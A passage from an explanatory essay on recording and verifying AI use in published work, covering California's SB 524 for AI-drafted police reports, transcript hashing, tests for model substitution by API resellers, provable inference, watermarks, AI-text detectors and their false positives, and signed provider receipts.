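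A proof checker also can't settle who deserves credit. Liu reports that OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, all with Lean proofs, and that researchers in the field suspected some key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A log of what the model read during the session could help resolve such a dispute, though it wouldn't show what the model had learned in training.

The breakfast report is an intermediate case. A reader can check each claim by opening the study, but can't tell from the report which studies are missing. If the search tool found six trials showing no benefit and the model left them out, the level 4 log might be the only practical way to discover this without repeating the whole search.

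### Links, cards, checklists and tags

A shared chat link is the easiest way to publish a transcript, but it leaves out the system prompt and may leave out uploaded files and the pages the model read. The link also stops working if the author deletes it or the provider drops the feature, so a journal or school should save its own copy when the author submits the work.

An AI-use card is a standard form on which authors list their tools, versions and dates, and what each tool did at each stage of a project. It makes disclosures easier to compare and reminds authors of uses they might forget. However, it contains only the author's description of the work. The breakfast analyst could honestly have ticked "claims checked" without revealing that she had checked them against a newspaper.

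Programmers can record AI use as they work. They save changes to code in small batches called commits, and they or their coding assistant can add a tag that names the AI as a co-author. Someone who later finds a bug can look up the commit that introduced it and see whether AI was involved. But the tag applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the AI wrote, and it normally leaves out the prompt.

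For studies of language models, Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist with three questions:

- Do any of the main claims depend on a model's behaviour holding more generally?
- If so, have the authors clearly identified a stable system that others can use to test the claim?
- Have they given enough information about the model to support it?

An author who used a model only to generate solutions and checked them by other means can answer "No" to the first question and skip the rest. On the second question, a model available only through a chat window or API generally doesn't qualify unless the provider guarantees that the whole system, including its filters, is stable. Authors can still answer "No" and justify it, for example because they are studying how people use a popular product. The checklist therefore requires detail only where the conclusion depends on it, unlike most of the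 journal rules described earlier.

### California's police reports

California has gone further than most of the rules on AI disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. It covers programs such as Axon's Draft One, which can write a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires each law enforcement agency to do the following when AI writes all or part of an official report:

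- identify every AI program used, and state prominently that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part"
- have the officer sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true
- keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report
- keep an audit trail for the same period, identifying the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage it used

The first draft is the most valuable of these. The digital-rights group EFF argued that the draft would help defence lawyers and judges see which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. Suppose the signed report states that a man "reached for his waistband". If the phrase is in the AI draft but the footage shows him reaching for his phone, the program probably made the mistake. If the draft has "reached for his phone", the officer changed it and can be questioned about why. Under the law, an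 AI draft isn't the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't simply treat a mistake in the draft as something the officer said.

The law doesn't require a record of the model's version, its settings or any vendor instructions. Without these, an outsider could trace an error in one report but would find it hard to tell whether the same fault had affected hundreds of others. The section also doesn't set how long agencies must keep the footage, which an outsider would need to compare with the draft.

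As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft and identify anyone who made changes. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the Assembly narrowed the audit trail and limited some provisions to first drafts and official reports. The enacted law therefore does not require a record of who changed what when two officers edit a report before one signs it.

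### What a fuller record costs

Privacy is often the strongest reason not to publish a full record. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), which uses records from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, deliberately leaves the raw prompts, responses and records out of its public files, so readers can check the analysis but not the original exchanges. California's law restricts what AI vendors can do with police data but lets them use it to improve their systems, and some people who appear in police footage might object to that. Lawyers' prompts may also be privileged.

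Text takes up little storage, but other records can take up a lot. The 37 experiments in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* take up 3.3 gigabytes, and the full transcripts for *Same Quantity, Different Answer* were too large for its supplementary archive, so readers have to ask the author for them. A 31-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 62 gigabytes, which a university can easily store but a student may not want on a laptop.

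Transcripts take longer to read than to store. At two minutes each, Yang and Wang's 4,860 replies would take 162 hours to read. Few referees would do this, so an archive needs an index and links from the paper's claims to the replies behind them. An unsorted folder of transcripts may disclose everything but make mistakes harder to find.

Keeping these records is hardest for people who work alone. A large laboratory can write software that logs every request, while a freelance translator may have to copy each chat by hand. If a rule required all six levels from everyone, only people with open-weight models and their own servers could comply.

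A sensible rule would require more detail when a mistake could do serious harm and when a reader can't easily check the result. It would also distinguish what the author has to keep from what the author has to publish. Keeping a private record takes much less work than preparing one for strangers, and an editor or judge can ask for it if a problem comes up.

| Work | Can a reader check the result? | What to keep | What to show |
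|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the grammar of a blog post | Yes, by reading it | Nothing | At most, one sentence |
| A proof that a computer has checked | Yes, by running the check | Name, date and formal proof files | The proof files and a plain account of the AI's role |
| The charity's literature summary | Each claim, but not what is missing | Levels 1 to 5 | The sources and the search method, with the log on request |
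| An expert's report on a child's care | Hardly | Levels 1 to 5 | The method, with the transcript if the court asks |
| A study of how a model behaves | Only from the answers | Levels 1 to 4, and level 6 for an open-weight model | All the answers, unless they are confidential |

An author with time for only one of these steps should usually save the full chat the same day, along with any files and pages the model used. A provider's changelog may later help identify the model, and the author may remember what she checked, but an unsaved answer can't be recovered from the changelog or from her memory of the checks.

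## How can a reader check that the record is true?

Most of these records come from the author. Pupils could fake the screenshots that JCQ accepts, because anyone can edit the text of a web page with the browser's tools before capturing it. A shared link is better evidence because the text is stored on the provider's server, where the author can't rewrite it. But a pupil who asked for an outline in one chat and the whole essay in another could still share the first and leave out the second.

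### Hashes and timestamps

An author can at least prove that she hasn't changed a transcript since a certain day. She computes its hash, a fingerprint of the file that is 64 characters long if she uses the common function SHA-256. Changing "attendance" to "maths scores" would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. She sends the hash to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. When she later produces the transcript, a reader can hash it and confirm that the same file existed on that date. The check works even if the model never gives the same answer again, a point that *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes about signed records in general.

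The timestamp doesn't show where the text came from or whether the file is complete. The author could have typed the chatbot's answers herself, or run a prompt ten times and logged only the answer she liked. If a model gives that answer on one run in five, ten runs will produce it at least once about 89% of the time.

A researcher can make selective logging harder by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Announcing the number of runs in advance also helps, because readers then know how many entries to expect. Neither step reveals unlogged runs that she made in another browser window.

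Suzuki's system for assessing medical device documents records a hash at every stage, from extracting the text to writing the assessment. Suzuki interrupted some reruns, reordered others and moved one to another machine with the same type of GPU. The hashes still matched for all 337 documents and 776 assessments. A match shows that the recorded set-up produces the recorded output, which a stored copy of the output can't show by itself. An invented answer would almost certainly fail this check, but the check requires an open-weight model and a tightly controlled set-up.

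### Which model answered?

Even an honest author may be wrong about which model she used, because a reseller may supply a different one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official API isn't available. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team examined 24 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) at three of the services, and 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the known output patterns of different models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's API, while the model that the unofficial services sold under that name got about 37%.

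Model equality testing is an earlier way to check such a service. It compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. If $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ are the average similarities within each set and $S_{AB}$ is the average between the sets, the distance is

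$$D = S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2S_{AB}$$

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 30 positions on average, while two answers from different sets match at 20. The distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 20), or 20. It would be close to 0 if both sets came from the same model. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 20, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and count how often the distance is at least 20.

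In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A company can fail the test without committing fraud, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money or by making a mistake in its settings. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang, a co-author of the study, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. Its endpoints all passed, but the researchers say they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

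A dishonest service can be harder to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated services that did this with 10% of requests, while allowing for the different settings that honest services use. In these simulations, an adapted version of model equality testing caught none of the substitutions with 200 requests. The paper's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the answers that remain surprising after an adjustment for temperature. It caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test scenarios, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In one scenario, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution.

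These tests help a researcher choose a service, but they are little help in checking an old citation. API-TAIL needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-6 or Claude. Model equality testing works on a closed model only if someone has answers to compare with, such as their own from last month. It may then reveal a silent update. Both test how the service behaves now, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes today may use another model tomorrow.

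### What the provider would have to do

A particular past answer can be checked if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider and the checker use the same random seed. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the finished answer to see which token the model would have picked at each step. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Fu and colleagues found that rounding can shift probabilities between honest runs, so the method measures how far the tokens diverge instead of requiring a perfect match. After 300 tokens, it almost perfectly distinguished a full-quality model from one compressed to 4 bits per number.

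To check the record, a reader needs the weights, the settings and the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts could make this check.

Trusted hardware lets a provider give evidence of what software it loaded without showing anyone the model's weights. The chip isolates the program and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), and a reader can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) saw this as a possible way to prove which model answered. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that the reader must instead trust the chip company and its security, and that the provider is tied to certain chips.

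Cryptographic proofs require less trust. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that this model produced each response. The provider can't swap the model afterwards, and the reader never sees the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, notes that FlashProve works with a context of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than Claude's system prompt alone.

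Song also objects that FlashProve proves the calculation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real services use rounded decimals, and the two can diverge on long texts. FlashProve-Next instead lets the service run normally and then checks random samples of the computation. This gives a looser guarantee, since under the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. In tests, one proof for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds to generate on a GPU. A reader's computer can check a proof of the same size in about 10 milliseconds.

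| Method | What the checker needs | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Trusted answers to compare with | Nothing |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | Nothing |
| DiFR, using the output text | The weights, settings and full prompt | Share the random seed, unless the temperature is 0 |
| Trusted hardware | The expected software measurement, and trust in the chip maker | Run the model on suitable chips |
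| FlashProve | The provider's published commitment | Compute a proof for each response |

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proof systems for language models cover only the model's own computation, not the tools it uses, so a dishonest provider could invent a web search result and then prove that the model processed it correctly.

### Watermarks

Another way to trace text is to mark it as the model writes. A watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key and the preceding text to label a random share of the vocabulary "green" before each token, then raises the scores of the green tokens. When Gao and colleagues tested this watermark, they added 2.5 to each green score, which would raise a combined green probability of 25% to about 80%. The watermark makes little difference where one token is almost certain, as in the middle of a famous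 name.

Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In a text of $T$ tokens, where green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing about the watermark should use about $\gamma T$ of them. If the text contains $g$, the detector calculates

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose the text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and 80 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 50. Dividing the difference, 30, by the square root of 37.5, about 6.12, gives a $z$ of about 4.9. If each token had an independent 25% chance of being green, fewer than one text in 400,000 would contain 80 or more. Short passages are much harder to identify. With 8 green tokens out of 20, the same share, $z$ is only 1.5.

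Google uses a slightly different method, SynthID, for text from Gemini. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each one secret scores that depend on a key and the preceding tokens. The software then compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and adds the winner to the text. A detector with the key checks whether the tokens in a passage have unusually high scores.

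Editing can weaken the signal. If someone replaced half of the 200 tokens in the example with their own words, $z$ would fall to about 2.4.

A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular provider's system produced a passage, but a missing one means little. The author might have used another company's model, or an open-weight model with the watermark turned off. A watermark also doesn't reveal the prompt. And because it changes which words the model picks, it can make a service fail a model equality test even if the service is running the model it claims to run.

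### Detectors

AI detectors need no cooperation from the provider. Developers train them on examples of human and AI writing, and the best commercial ones now rarely mistake human writing for AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human-written texts through Pangram and GPTZero. Both classified every one correctly and also caught all the AI-written texts in the study. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used general-purpose language models as detectors and found false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 English documents reliably known to be human-written. The rate was higher on newer documents, but some of those may have involved AI. Such tests will get harder to run as it becomes harder to be sure that a recent text is human.

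A detector that makes no errors on 200 human-written texts could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, a chatbot wrote 50 of them, and the detector catches all 50. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it would also flag about 14 of the 950 honest essays, so more than a fifth of the accused students would be innocent. If a chatbot had written only 10 of the essays, most of the accused students would be innocent. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about one honest essay in either case.

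The school's choice of threshold can matter as much as the detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both GPTZero and Pangram had low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results also counted. A school that treats every "mixed" result as cheating would therefore accuse far more honest students than one that acts only on "AI" labels.

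Detectors also give conflicting results. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors' labels differed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated and GPTZero labelled human. The comparison doesn't show which was right. Detectors may be especially likely to flag academic writing wrongly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detector scores tended to be higher for texts with more academic vocabulary and long words, but the correlations were only about 0.3 and don't give an error rate.

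Even a perfect detector couldn't show a teacher what the student contributed. One student might interview 20 people, work out an argument and ask Claude to improve her English. Another might give Claude only the essay title and submit the result. A detector could label both essays "AI". *Frontier models need only one text* treats human ideas in AI prose as a separate category, but even a correct result wouldn't show who found the sources or checked the figures.

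The label also depends on how the detector defines AI writing. That paper counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, although the lightest edits in one of its test sets change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. A lightly edited essay could therefore be "AI prose" by one definition and "human" by the other, even when both programs work as intended.

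### Signed files and writing histories

C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator can use it to record how someone made or changed a picture. The signature certifies which tool or organisation made the record and that nobody has altered the signed content since, but not that the caption is true. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and some websites remove it from uploaded pictures.

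The C2PA standard is more useful for a newspaper's AI illustrations than for its articles or for an essay, because copying a paragraph into an email normally doesn't copy the record. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, adds that C2PA focuses on the history of media files, not on exchanges with a chatbot.

For text, a recorded writing history may be more helpful. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, and Grammarly's Authorship tool records which passages the writer typed, pasted or generated with AI. A 1,500-word essay pasted in all at once looks different from one that a student typed, cut and rearranged over four evenings. But the history covers only what happened in that program. It is lost if the student copies the finished text into a new file, and it can mislead if she reads ChatGPT's answer on her phone and types it out.

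Critics object that compulsory keystroke records amount to surveillance. The records can show when a student worked, how long she paused, and which sentences she deleted. A teacher checking only for ChatGPT use might also learn that she has insomnia or difficulty with spelling. It would be fairer to let students keep the history themselves and show it only if someone challenged their work. A student whose work a detector had wrongly flagged could then use the history to clear herself, without her teacher monitoring how everyone else writes.

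### A receipt from the provider

A provider could make the author's log far more credible by signing a receipt for each answer, listing the model snapshot, settings, time, and hashes of the prompt and output. The author would keep the transcript, and a reader could hash it, compare the results with the receipt, and check the provider's signature. If the author had changed a word, the hashes would not match. Unlike a timestamp, the receipt would show that a particular service had returned this answer to this prompt. Readers could still check it after the provider had retired the model, as long as they could find the provider's public key.

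Guan proposes such receipts in AEX, which adds a signature to an API's ordinary reply. The signature links the hash of the request to the hash of the response. Requests normally include the model identifier and any settings the programmer chose, so the signature can cover those too. If another company rewrites the request on its way to the model, that company can add a signed record of the change. Guan also suggests including a random number in each request, because someone could otherwise work out a short prompt by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results with the recorded hash. So far, Guan has built a prototype and tested it on a simulated service.

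*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a similar receipt, called Sello, for the actions of AI agents. The service that an agent uses, such as a booking site, signs hashes of what it received and returned, along with the result and the time. It then publishes the encrypted receipt to a log. Unlike AEX, which concerns the model's text, Sello would help show what an agent did.

Researchers can already save most of this information without a signature. For each request, *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) records the snapshot that produced the response, the provider's identifier for the response, and hashes of the request and response. A reader still has to trust that the researchers recorded these details truthfully, unless the provider is willing to look up the identifier.

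Song dismisses signed receipts as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That objection is right if the reader suspects the provider of secretly using a cheaper model. But teachers, judges and editors usually have more reason to doubt the author, and OpenAI has little reason to forge one student's chat. A receipt would add much less if the author ran an open-weight model on their own server. If the charity with the breakfast report did this, it would be signing receipts for its own work.

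Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't prove which weights the provider used, that there were no hidden prompts, or that the answer is true. A provider could partly address the problem of hidden prompts by adding a hash of its system prompt, which would show whether two chats had the same instructions without revealing them.

Receipts wouldn't stop selective reporting either. An author who ran a prompt ten times would have ten valid receipts and could show only one. Numbering the receipts for each account would show that some were missing, unless she had used a second account. A receipt also can't show what the author did with the answer. Even if OpenAI had issued a signed receipt for ChatGPT's reply to Benj Edwards, the quotations in Ars Technica would still have been false.
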